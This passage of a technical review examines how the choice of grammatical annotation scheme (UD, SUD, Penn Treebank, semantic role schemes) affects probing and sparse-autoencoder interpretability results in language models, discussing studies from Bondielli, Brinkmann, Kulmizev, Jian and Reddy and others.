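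The groups differ greatly in size. According to the counts and percentages in the paper's appendix, coordinating conjunctions need only 4 features, while adjectives need 81. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to vocabulary. A class with a few unchanging words, such as "and", "or" and "but", needs only a few features that each respond to one word, and none of them has to represent coordination. Group size therefore depends on which words UD puts in the class. If UD combined coordinating and subordinating conjunctions, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* does, the combined class would probably need more features than coordinating conjunctions do now, even though the model would be the same.

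The sizes also change from layer to layer. Subordinating conjunctions need 7 features at layer 2, 51 at layer 15 and 17 at layer 30, while adpositions need 71, 35 and 16. The total stays close to 500, and the researchers describe the changes as a redistribution within a stable structure. But someone would conclude from layer 2 alone that subordinating conjunctions are represented much more compactly than adpositions, and from layer 15 alone that the opposite is true.

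The autoencoder itself may cause some classes to need several features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a problem called absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some words because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for US cities doesn't fire on New York or Detroit. Absorption gets worse as autoencoders get wider. If an autoencoder had one feature for determiners and another for "the", the determiner feature might miss every "the", and the class would need at least two features even if the model represented it in a single direction. Bondielli and colleagues used one autoencoder per layer and acknowledge that their results may depend on how those autoencoders were trained.

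### Accuracy and word forms

The researchers also trained a single classifier to choose among all 17 classes. The table shows its performance with different inputs. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 17 classes.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
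| Sparse features, random labels | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives a macro-F1 of 0.97 for sparse features with the real labels, but its table gives 0.78. The 0.97 is apparently a mistake, because the text also puts the gap between real and random labels at 34 to 37 points. That roughly fits 0.78, whereas 0.97 would make the gap 55 points.

The 498 selected features carry information about UD's classes. With those features alone, cross-validation accuracy was 0.87. It fell to 0.69 when the researchers replaced half of them with randomly chosen features, and to 0.24 when they replaced all of them. A classifier that labeled every word a noun would have scored about 0.17.

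An accuracy of 0.88 on these labels requires no sensitivity to context, because a classifier that used only embeddings was as accurate as the classifier that used sparse features from layer 30. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before it uses any context, so "drink" has the same embedding in "to drink" and "the drink", and a classifier that uses only embeddings must give both the same class.

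Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the random-label control that word identity plays a minor role. The control does show that the classifier isn't just memorising a label for each word, since it would then have done as well on the random labels. But embeddings of similar words tend to be similar, so a classifier can learn that one region of the space contains mostly nouns. It would then do well on real labels and poorly on random ones without using context. A stricter test would score only words that occur in several classes, such as "drink" and "since". The raw activations scored four points higher than the embeddings, which suggests that the model has some contextual information about word class that the sparse features mostly failed to capture.

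### How many groups respond to one word

To find out whether each group responds only to its own class, the researchers turned to GUM's test sentences, which they had not used to select features. Let M_{c,d} be the share of the words in class c on which at least one feature from the group for class d fires. The distinctiveness of class c is

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{d} M_{c,d}}$$

The sum is the average number of groups that fire on a word of class c. If all 17 groups fired equally often, D would be 1/17, or 0.06. The mean was 0.27, which implies that three or four groups typically fire on each word, since a word's own group nearly always fires. The table gives the figures for seven classes. The fourth column divides M_{c,c} by D(c), and the last gives the precision of the 17-way classifier that used only the 498 features.

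| Class | Features in group | Distinctiveness | Groups firing per word | Classifier precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.26 | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Adposition | 16 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 17 | 0.22 | 4.4 | 0.66 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 0.36 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.85 |

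The precision figures are probably somewhat too high. They cover 177,410 words, about 70% of the treebank, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on the training sentences.

Bondielli and colleagues explain a distinctiveness of 1 as meaning that a group fires only on its own class, but their formula gives a class a lower value when other groups also fire on its words. Suppose the noun group fired on every word in the treebank and every other group fired only on its own class. Nouns would have a distinctiveness of 1 because no other group fired on them, even though the noun group could not tell nouns from anything else. Verbs would have a distinctiveness of 0.5 because the noun group also fired on them, even though the verb group fired only on verbs. Precision measures whether a group fires outside its own class.

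Their experiment with simple invented sentences, such as "I see the dog", does measure precision. The groups fired on 94% of the words in their own classes, but only 19% of their firings were on the right class. Each sentence followed a template that fixed the class of every word, so annotation mistakes can't explain the low precision. Some of the errors come from features that fire on the first word of a sentence whatever its class. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence, these features stopped firing on "I" and fired on "1" instead. Such a feature produces a large share of the errors in sentences of three or four words, so precision may well be higher on ordinary text.

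### Overlaps that may come from the labels

The interjection group also fires on words of many other classes. Bondielli and colleagues think this plausibly reflects annotation conventions, because annotators label words such as "like", "well" and "God" as interjections when speakers use them for pragmatic effect. These words share little besides that use, so a probe for interjections has to rely partly on features that respond to the words themselves, and those features also fire when "like" is a preposition or "well" is an adverb. The 17-way classifier labeled about 4,600 words as interjections, but only about 1,650 of them were annotated as interjections.

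Interjections are also rare, which makes low precision more likely under any scheme. UD's classes for symbols and for miscellaneous words are rarer still and have precisions of 0.33 and 0.14. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the 0.66 precision of subordinating conjunctions. The training text contains 2,878 of them, not far below its 3,368 numerals, which have a precision of 0.88.

To explain the overlap between subordinating conjunctions and adpositions, the researchers point to words such as "by", "after" and "since", which UD tags as either. The invented "before" feature would produce the same overlap. Most of it would disappear under the Penn Treebank's IN tag, which covers both. The subordinating-conjunction group also overlaps with verbs, which the researchers connect with regularities of position in the sentence. Merging the tags would not remove that overlap.

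Other overlaps probably involve both the model and the scheme. The noun and proper-noun groups often fire together, which counts as confusion under UD because it separates the two classes, but would count as success under a scheme that treated proper nouns as a kind of noun. The overlap between adjectives and nouns partly reflects nouns that modify other nouns, and the overlap between verbs and nouns partly reflects pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink". Almost any scheme would label the two words in such a pair differently, so the features there do seem to respond to the word's form.

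Bondielli and colleagues did not test these explanations by changing the labels. One test would be to merge adpositions and subordinating conjunctions, repeat the analysis, and compare the rise in distinctiveness with the rise from merging other pairs of classes. The comparison is needed because merging any two classes raises distinctiveness a little or leaves it unchanged. Comparing releases of GUM could give similar evidence, since its editors revise the labels between releases.

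The paper recommends judging claims about features against theoretically grounded lists of categories, not only against the examples on which a feature fires most strongly. Its results support this. One feature has by far the largest weight in the determiner probe, and its strongest examples might all be determiners, but the class needs 11 features to reach 95% coverage. A feature's strongest examples leave out the words it misses and its weaker firings on other classes, while a fully labelled text includes both. However, the recommendation does not specify which list of categories to use, and for words like "since" the choice affects whether an overlap counts as an error.

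### Grammatical properties in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They kept only grammatical concepts with UD annotations in at least six of those languages. Each probe received the sum of the layer-16 activations for all the tokens in a sentence, so it learned to predict whether the sentence contains, for example, a past-tense form, without having to locate it.

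To estimate each feature's influence on a probe, the researchers used attribution patching. This method compares two inputs that differ in some property and estimates how an output m would change if one gave a component a in the first input the activation that it has in the second:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The derivative measures how sensitive m is to the component, and the bracket is the change in the component's activation. The researchers used a more accurate version that evaluates the derivative at ten points between the two activations. They used the probe's score before conversion to a probability as m, whereas many studies use how much more strongly the model predicts one next word than another.

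This choice makes the calculation much simpler than the general method. The probe and the autoencoder use the same layer, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, **w** · Σ**x**ₜ plus a constant. If only feature i changes, the sparse decomposition of **x** gives the change in the score exactly:

$$\Delta m=(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\sum_t \Delta f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

A feature has a large effect if its direction **v**ᵢ is close to the direction of the probe's weights **w** and its coefficient changes a lot between the inputs. The formula does not include the model's later layers, so the effect would be the same even if the model never used the feature to produce its output. The effect depends on the UD labels through **w**, because the researchers obtained **w** by training the probe to predict those labels.

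The overlap between languages on a concept is the number of features shared by their sets of 32 most influential features, divided by the number of distinct features across the sets. It reached 50% for some concepts. For two languages, this means about 21 of the 32 features are the same, whereas two sets drawn at random from tens of thousands of features would usually share none. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, although more than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English.

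The researchers then removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features lowered average performance for Llama-3-8B to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so those features account for most of the effect. The abstract calls the result "near-chance". Chance would be 50% for a choice between two equally common answers, so the probes kept some information.

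Performance could be expected to fall, because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the same probes, and setting a feature to zero removes its term from the probe's score. The ablation is informative because it compares widely shared features with the rest. This comparison gives good evidence that probes for different languages rely on the same small set of directions, but it does not show whether the model also relies on them.

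### Whether a shared label can create or hide sharing

UD uses the same names for grammatical properties in every language, such as "masculine" for a value of gender. Brinkmann and colleagues compared probes for labels with the same name in different languages. They trained a separate probe for each language, so a shared name alone can't make two probes depend on the same feature. If UD's "masculine" covered unrelated things in German and French, and the model represented them separately, the two probes' sets of 32 features would differ.

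Even when languages share a feature, a shared label can lead to the wrong description of it. The word for "table" is masculine in German and feminine in French, while English marks gender mainly on pronouns such as "he" and "she". A feature that influences the masculine probes in all three languages may respond to male people much more than to grammatical gender as a German grammar describes it. Treebanks can also be similar by accident. If past-tense sentences in several treebanks came mostly from news reports, a feature for news reports could influence all the past-tense probes. It would not have to fire on verbs, because the probes receive whole sentences.

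Brinkmann and colleagues provide a partial check by comparing the features of different grammatical concepts. On average, two concept values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, so most features are fairly specific to one label. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. The researchers attribute this to the many pronouns and adjectives that mark both at once, such as French "il". Because of this overlap, a feature's presence in the masculine set is weak evidence that it represents masculine gender.

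Labels can also hide features that the model shares across languages. If one treebank labelled a verb form as past tense and another labelled its equivalent as perfective aspect, a comparison of past-tense probes would leave out the second language even if the model treated the two forms alike. According to the study's appendix, some languages are missing for a given concept because they don't inflect for it or because UD doesn't annotate it. Missing annotation leaves fewer languages in which researchers can observe a feature, and the six-language threshold removes some concepts altogether. Differences in how teams apply a label could also push a shared feature below the top 32 in one language. The 50% figure could therefore be too low as a measure of what the model shares, although for the reasons above it could overstate how much grammar is shared.

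### Effects on the model's translations

Brinkmann and colleagues answer part of this objection with a translation experiment whose outcome is the text the model writes. They changed tense, number or gender in English, French, German and Turkish (Turkish has no grammatical gender). For each concept, they inspected the multilingual features and chose the one whose firings were easiest to interpret. They then set that feature to a multiple of its highest observed value while the model translated a sentence. If the model uses the feature to represent past tense, it should translate a present-tense sentence into the past tense.

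To score the results, they generated each translation with and without the intervention. They then fed both translations back to the model without the intervention and compared the probes' predictions. Changing one feature was often enough to reverse the prediction for the intended concept, though it often failed for some concepts. Predictions for the other concepts rarely changed.

The second pass is important because the feature is not set artificially while the probe makes its prediction. If the prediction changes, the words of the translation must have changed, so the feature affects the model's output. This is much stronger evidence than the ablation results. But the score still comes from a probe trained on UD labels, and a probe that had learned to recognise news reports instead of past tense could produce the same result. The test for side effects has a similar gap, because it can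 detect only changes in concepts with UD labels and could miss a change in a sentence's meaning or style.

The researchers also directly examined translations of sentences from Flores-101, a collection of texts with translations in 101 languages, and printed examples in which the intended words changed. A reader can recognise a change from "is" to "was" as a change of tense without UD. These examples are selected, however, and the researchers report that some interventions failed or produced degenerate text. They had to adjust the intervention strength for each concept and language, and they note that the values used often exceed those that occur naturally. The experiment therefore shows how a feature can affect the output when researchers force it to fire strongly, which may differ from its usual role.

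It also covers only one feature per concept, out of the many that influenced the probes. Brinkmann and colleagues observed informally that some features that strongly affected a probe did not similarly affect what the model wrote. They suggest that a model may represent a concept without using the same feature to produce it. Alternatively, the probe may have relied on something that merely accompanies the UD label. In either case, influence on a probe identifies candidate features, and each needs its own test on the output before one can say the model uses it.

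### Other studies with treebank or tagger labels

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* shows how much a change of categories can improve a score. The researchers studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used about 200,000 words of the Brown Corpus and calculated an AUC for how well membership in a tag group predicted a feature's firing. For a yes-or-no predictor like this, the AUC is the average of the share of firing words that belong to the group and the share of non-firing words that don't. A useless predictor scores 0.5.

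Merging similar Brown tags, such as singular and plural nouns, produced groups that mostly predicted feature firing poorly. Further combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words" gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many features in the early layers. No Brown tag corresponds to this class. Without it, the same features might have looked like weak detectors of nouns or verbs, or like noise.

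The new class may be closer to the model's own distinction than any of the original tags. But the researchers proposed it after the other groups of tags had failed, and a search through enough combinations would find a good match for many features. In their own example, two features at layer 2 point in nearly opposite directions. One fires on words with a lot of meaning, and the other fires on function words and proper nouns. The new class counts proper nouns as meaningful, which suggests that its boundary is in the wrong place. The mapping also counts interjections as nouns, so it classifies "oh" as a meaningful word. The appendix calls the tags Penn Treebank tags, although AT for articles and BEDZ for "was" come from the Brown scheme.

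Chanin and colleagues used labels to choose between autoencoder designs. They tested variants of a design that forces its first features to reconstruct the activations without help from later ones, which should encourage those features to represent general concepts. They regarded parts of speech as very general concepts that the first features should learn, so one of their tests measured how well a single feature could predict each of seven Penn Treebank tags. One of these tags, IN, covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, so an autoencoder with a single feature for all uses of "before" would have an advantage over one that separated the preposition from the conjunction. UD labels would reverse this advantage because they separate the two. The effect on this study is probably small, because IN was one tag among seven and the researchers also used several measures unrelated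 to word classes. But if developers repeatedly chose designs by such scores, their autoencoders would come to reflect one scheme's categories.

In other studies, the labels come from software. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses a different method to find learned features, based on how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, and compares them with grammatical labels that the Stanza parser assigned to simple children's stories. The researchers kept a label only if it appeared in at least about 30 examples and on 12 different words, and dropped labels that nearly duplicated others. These filters are sensible, but they operate on the parser's output, so a category that Stanza consistently missed would fail the frequency test and no feature could be matched to it.

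In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder in which some features change slowly from one word to the next. They expected those features to represent topics and the rest to represent grammar. To measure grammatical information, they trained probes to predict the word classes that the spaCy tagger assigned to words in exam questions, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They found that their design represented topics much better than earlier autoencoders, with little or no loss of grammatical information.

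Random tagging mistakes should leave the ranking of the autoencoders mostly unchanged, but systematic ones could favour an autoencoder whose features follow the form of words. Small differences in score are therefore the hardest to interpret. In one comparison, Bhalla and colleagues halved the share of slowly changing features, and the grammar score rose by one percentage point. The gain could mean that the autoencoder captured more grammar, or only that its features matched spaCy's wrong labels on a few more words.

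## Comparisons of grammatical theories on the same text

The overlaps between word classes that Bondielli and colleagues observed might come from the model or from UD. A direct test would change only the annotation scheme and keep the model, features and text fixed. No one appears to have published such a test on sparse features with two theories of grammar. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* comes closest, but it regrouped Brown Corpus tags into coarser categories without changing the theory behind them.

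Researchers have compared grammatical theories on the same text, mostly between 2020 and 2022, using the older models BERT and ELMo (a smaller language model from 2018). They studied dense activations or attention weights instead of sparse features. Their results conflict, for reasons that matter to anyone who labels sparse features.

### The structural probe

Kulmizev and colleagues used the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to find whole trees in a model's activations. It predicts how many links separate two words in the tree, rather than a label for one word. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", the path from "dog" to "room" has two links under UD, through "chased", and four under SUD, through "has", "chased" and "from".

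The probe has two parts, one for distance and one for depth:

$$\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2\approx d(i,j),\qquad \lVert B'\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2\approx \text{depth}(i)$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the model's activation vector for word i, d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j, and a word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. "Room" has a depth of 1 under UD and 3 under SUD. The probe learns the matrices B and B′ from a treebank by minimising the average absolute difference between the two sides.

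Squared distances can represent any tree exactly. Suppose each link in a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and crossing a link means moving one unit in that direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of links between them. A model could therefore hold the UD tree in some directions of its activation space and the SUD tree in others, so a high score for one scheme is not evidence against the other.

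To build a tree from these numbers, Kulmizev and colleagues treated the shallower word in each pair as a possible head of the deeper one, then chose the tree with the smallest total distance. They trained separate probes on UD trees and on the same trees converted to SUD, and compared the probes' UAS on held-out sentences.

### UD and SUD in 13 languages

The UD probes did better on average. With BERT, the advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all the layers. The 4-point difference was statistically significant, as was the corresponding difference for ELMo. Treebank size did not explain the result, since cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, hardly changed the gap between the schemes.

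The languages vary widely around the average. The table shows nine of the 13 languages, with the height of their trees (the number of links on the longest path from the root to a leaf).

| Language | Adpositions (% of words) | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Scheme with better probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
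| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | UD |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | Little difference |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | Unclear |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | Little difference |

The paper is inconsistent about Turkish. Its results section groups Turkish with Basque and Finnish as languages that lean towards SUD, but its conclusion reports no clear preference. It also quotes what appear to be BERT scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which would be a large advantage for UD.

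UD's advantage over SUD tended to be larger in languages where conversion to SUD makes the trees much taller, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 13 languages. Basque, Finnish and Turkish use word endings for much of what Italian expresses with prepositions and auxiliaries. They have few of the function words that the two schemes treat differently, so their UD and SUD trees are similar.

Most of the gap between UD and SUD probes came from function words. In UD, "from" depends on "room", which is usually close by and easy to find. In SUD, "from" depends on whatever the whole phrase modifies, which might be "chased" or "cat". In UD, "room" has to attach to one of those same two words, yet UD probes did better than SUD probes on nouns and about as well on pronouns, so their gain on prepositions was not offset by a loss on nouns.

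Kulmizev and colleagues suggest that SUD's extra levels of hierarchy are harder for a model to encode. Part of UD's advantage could also come from the way the probe learns rather than from the contents of the activations. Training penalises errors in the distance between every pair of words, but the final tree depends mainly on which words are closest. Taller trees contain larger distances, so more of the training error comes from distances that hardly affect the score.

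SUD trees do not appear to be harder to learn than UD trees. Parsers trained on SUD reached a UAS of 89.6 and an LAS of 86.8, compared with 89.9 and 86.5 for their UD counterparts, and neither difference was significant. A learner with enough freedom can therefore reproduce either scheme.

However, these parsers had more freedom than the probes, because their training also changed BERT itself. Their design comes from *75 Languages, 1 Model* (Kondratyuk and Straka, 2019), which found that training BERT on UD reduced a structural probe's errors in recovering UD trees by 41%, so the training moves a model's activations towards the scheme. The control shows that BERT can learn both schemes equally well, but not that both were equally easy to recover from it before that training. Parsers' scores can also differ between schemes. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency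 Parsing* (2025), parsers mostly scored better on UD than on altered versions of its trees, and measures of complexity and learnability could not fully explain why.

### The opposite result from attention weights

In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) compared the same two schemes and found a large advantage for SUD. They used BERT's attention weights, which determine how much information each word's representation takes from every other word. They linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total attention, without training on a treebank.

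Attention also connects words for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as similar meaning. To reduce this effect, Jian and Reddy replaced words one at a time with alternatives generated by BERT. For example, "the kids run" might become "the girls run". The grammatical links should stay the same while the other connections change, so averaging attention over ten such sentences should make the grammatical links stand out. A tagger restricted the replacements to words with the same UD word class, so this step did partly depend on UD.

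The score was the share of the treebank's links that the trees contained, ignoring which word was the head. On 1,000 English sentences, it was 46.4% for UD and 59.0% for SUD. The substitutions explain little of this gap, because attention on the original sentences alone gave 44.3% for UD and 56.0% for SUD.

Because the score ignores the direction of links, UD and SUD differ on a phrase like "from the room" only in which word connects it to the rest of the sentence. The attention trees recovered only 2.3% of UD's links between a verb and a noun like "room" in such phrases. Under SUD, where the verb connects to the preposition, the relations that cover these phrases had recall of roughly 64% to 79%. These relations also cover other constructions, so the comparison is approximate. In one of Jian and Reddy's examples, the tree links "told" to the "that" of the following clause. UD links "told"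 to the clause's verb, so the tree's link counts as an error even though it correctly attaches the clause to "told".

Jian and Reddy point out that their results conflict with those of Kulmizev and colleagues, and suggest that the two methods may recover different kinds of information. A structural probe learns from UD or SUD trees, so its score measures how easily a linear map can extract each tree from the activations. The attention trees use no such training, so their score measures which scheme better matches the model's strongest connections. If a model strongly connects "chased" with "from" and "from" with "room", an untrained method will find these SUD links. A trained probe could still learn the UD link between "chased" and "room", because the activations contain both steps.

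The studies also differ in ways unrelated to grammar. Jian and Reddy studied only English, with an English BERT, while Kulmizev and colleagues used multilingual BERT and scored the direction of links. English was not among the five languages with the clearest advantage for UD. No one has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

Another of Jian and Reddy's experiments shows how much training on a scheme can matter. BERT-base has 144 attention heads (unrelated to the heads of a dependency tree), which are separate sets of attention weights that tend to pick out different relationships. Jian and Reddy used a method from *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Rosa, 2020) to select the attention heads that best matched UD relations in annotated sentences. This raised the UD score to 62.0%, above the 59.0% for SUD without selection.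 They did not select attention heads with SUD labels, which would probably have raised the SUD score too.

Limisiewicz and colleagues saw that BERT's attention departed from UD's conventions in regular ways, so they altered the UD trees to resemble the structures they had observed before scoring the model. They say they did not intend to compare annotation guidelines, and the change was reasonable for their purpose. But a score against labels that researchers have adjusted to fit a model can't show that the model learned those categories independently. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, had similarly found attention heads that contradicted the standard annotation but still followed grammar.

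It is therefore misleading to say that a model "prefers" UD or SUD without naming the method. Such a preference also need not affect what the model writes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and found that the grammatical information probes recovered did not predict how well the models did on targeted grammar tests.

### Whether a scheme wins because its links are shorter

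Attention trees recover links between adjacent words much more often than longer links (76% versus 25% in Jian and Reddy's results for UD). SUD links are shorter on average than UD links, so SUD might score higher even if the trees mainly reflected word order.

The sentence about the dog illustrates the problem. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes joining each word to the next as a simple, strong baseline for English. Without using any grammar, this method would recover four of the eight links in the sentence's UD tree and five of the eight in its SUD tree, so SUD would score about 13 points higher. Jian and Reddy do not report this baseline for the two schemes.

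Their figures still allow a rough estimate. If a share a of the links are adjacent, the overall score is

$$\text{score}=0.761\,a+0.249\,(1-a)$$

UD's score of 0.464 implies that about 42% of its links are adjacent. If the same two recall rates applied to SUD, about 67% of its links would have to be adjacent to produce its score of 0.590. Anyone with the SUD treebank could check this by counting the adjacent links. If the share is lower, distance in this simple form explains only part of SUD's advantage.

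Structural probes have a similar bias. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, inserted adverbs between subjects and verbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". When the subject and verb were three words apart, the probes' accuracy in linking them fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The researchers think one cause is the training data, in which most links join adjacent words. The probes still did far better than a baseline based only on distance.

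But this bias should favour SUD, whose links average 3.00 words in the treebanks that Kulmizev and colleagues used, compared with 3.14 for UD. UD still scored higher, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the difference in average link length and the difference in score. So shorter links may help to explain the attention result, but they can't easily explain the opposite result from the probes.

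Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, provide a more detailed account of distance. They trained structural probes on five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and measured recovery separately for each of 42 grammatical relations. For BERT, they fitted this equation:

$$\text{recovery}=1.045-0.252\,\overline{\ln\delta}-0.082\,H_{\text{head}}+0.163\,\text{sd}(\ln\delta)$$

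Here δ is the number of words from one end of a link to the other, and the bar and "sd" denote the mean and standard deviation over all links of a relation. H_head measures the variety of head words, counting words with similar meanings as partial duplicates. Doubling the length of every link would lower predicted recovery by about 17 percentage points, and one more bit of variety among the heads would lower it by about 8. Together the three factors explain 74% of the variation between relations.

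Vigneaux and colleagues used only one scheme, Stanford Dependencies, so they did not test whether distance and variety explain the gap between UD and SUD. If their equation also applied to UD and SUD, variety would probably favour SUD, as distance does, because many words that depend on a noun or main verb in UD depend on a preposition or auxiliary in SUD, and prepositions and auxiliaries are far fewer than nouns and main verbs. Neither factor would then explain UD's advantage in 2020, which leaves tree height as the best-supported explanation.

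The result about variety may depend on the annotation scheme. The distance probe does not learn which word is the head, so its target for the link between "from" and "room" is the same in both schemes. But UD makes the noun the head, so the relation has a wide variety of heads, whereas it has little variety in SUD and Stanford Dependencies, which make the preposition the head. The equation would therefore predict different recovery rates for the same link. Vigneaux and colleagues found no similar effect for the variety of dependents, but UD would swap the head and dependent in every prepositional phrase. Repeating the analysis with UD labels would show whether the variety of heads itself matters.

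### A distinction that UD distances leave out

Both sides of the comparison between UD and SUD assume that the interesting structure is a dependency tree. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for structure that UD distances don't record. They studied 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so their results apply to much more recent models. They trained structural probes on UD trees and then measured probe distances in sets of three questions:

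- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

Under UD, the pronoun is one link from the verb in "he ate", "him eat" and "him to eat", so a probe that reproduced only UD distances should give the same value for all three. In most layers of every model, however, the distance was shortest for "he ate", longer for "him eat" and longest for "him to eat". The differences were modest, mostly 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of about 2 to 3.

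Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which grammar builds sentences in stages called phases. Words within one completed phase might be more tightly connected in a model. But the theory doesn't cover activations, and the explanation needs an extra assumption about how strongly different phases connect words. Simpler causes could also combine to produce the pattern. The extra word "to" could lengthen one distance, and the grammatical agreement between "he" and "ate" could shorten the other.

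To exclude such causes, Chen and Chin left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's activation at the main verb, for example replacing the activation for "expect" with the one for "think". In eight of the 13 models, all the distances they examined moved in the predicted directions. This supports the theory, but in the other five models at least one distance did not move as predicted, and they cannot explain why.

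The choice of scheme could also affect this study. Chen and Chin checked the link counts with the spaCy parser, whose labels follow a different scheme, though they argue that the two schemes agree on the relevant links. They also mention a competing analysis in which "him" depends on "expect", so that "him" and "eat" are two links apart. If the treebank used to train the probe applies this analysis to both "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", UD itself would predict that "he ate" has the shortest distance, and the word "to" could account for the remaining differences. This would not explain their finding that "what" is farthest from the embedded subject in the "think" question. Checking similar sentences in the treebank would show whether it uses this analysis.

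Chen and Chin conclude that UD-based scores give only a lower bound on the grammatical information in a model. The general point is sound, even if their example turns out to have another explanation. Two constructions with the same UD distance may differ inside the model, and a UD score does not measure that difference.

### Semantic roles under three schemes

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) asked whether the scheme also affects conclusions about where information is located in a model. They studied semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. Three schemes label these roles differently. In "I bought the book", PropBank gives "I" the numbered label Arg0, which it uses for the most agent-like participant of any verb. VerbNet uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent, and groups verbs into classes by their grammatical behaviour. FrameNet has separate roles for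 each type of situation, so "I" is a Buyer.

The researchers used sentences with labels from all three schemes, so the text was identical for each. For every scheme, they trained a probe on multilingual BERT to predict the role from the activations of the verb and the participant. The probe's input for a word was a weighted average over the layers:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}=\gamma\sum_{l}s_l\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)},\qquad \sum_l s_l=1$$

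The probe learned the weights s_l and the overall scale γ, with separate weights for the verb and the participant. A large weight means the layer was useful for predicting the label, though other layers may contain the same information. The table gives each probe's accuracy and the number of roles it had to distinguish.

| Scheme | Roles, English | Roles, German | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, German |
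|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 29 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

For the participant, the probes for every scheme relied on much the same layers as a probe for ordinary dependency relations. For the verb, the layer weights differed between schemes. In English, the PropBank probe again relied on the layers associated with syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which were also the most useful for identifying the word itself. A researcher with PropBank labels might therefore conclude that BERT handles roles as part of syntax, while one with FrameNet labels would conclude that roles depend heavily on the identity of the verb.

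This difference could come from the number of labels rather than the theory behind them, since a probe with 189 labels to choose from may need more information than one with five. German PropBank, which has only 10 roles, provides a partial test. Its probe used the verb's layers much as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did, so a short list of labels is not enough to produce the English PropBank pattern. The German labels came from a FrameNet-style corpus that other researchers had converted, partly automatically, to PropBank's format. As a result, German PropBank's numbered roles are consistent within a type of situation, whereas English PropBank assigns them without regard to situation types.

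The test is imperfect because it also changes the language, the text and the amount of data. The German corpus has about 5,500 labelled participants and the English one about 23,900. A stricter control would merge FrameNet's 189 English roles into five groups that ignore grammar, or split PropBank's five roles by verb. If the probe still relied on the lower layers with the merged FrameNet labels, the number of labels could not be the reason.

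A scheme's number of labels is hard to separate completely from its theory. FrameNet has many roles because it distinguishes a Buyer from other agents, and a probe can't predict "Buyer" without information about the verb. English PropBank's Arg0 is often the subject of an active verb, so a probe can usually predict it from syntax. This difference in content both makes FrameNet's list of roles longer and changes which layers help the probe.

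### What carries over to sparse features

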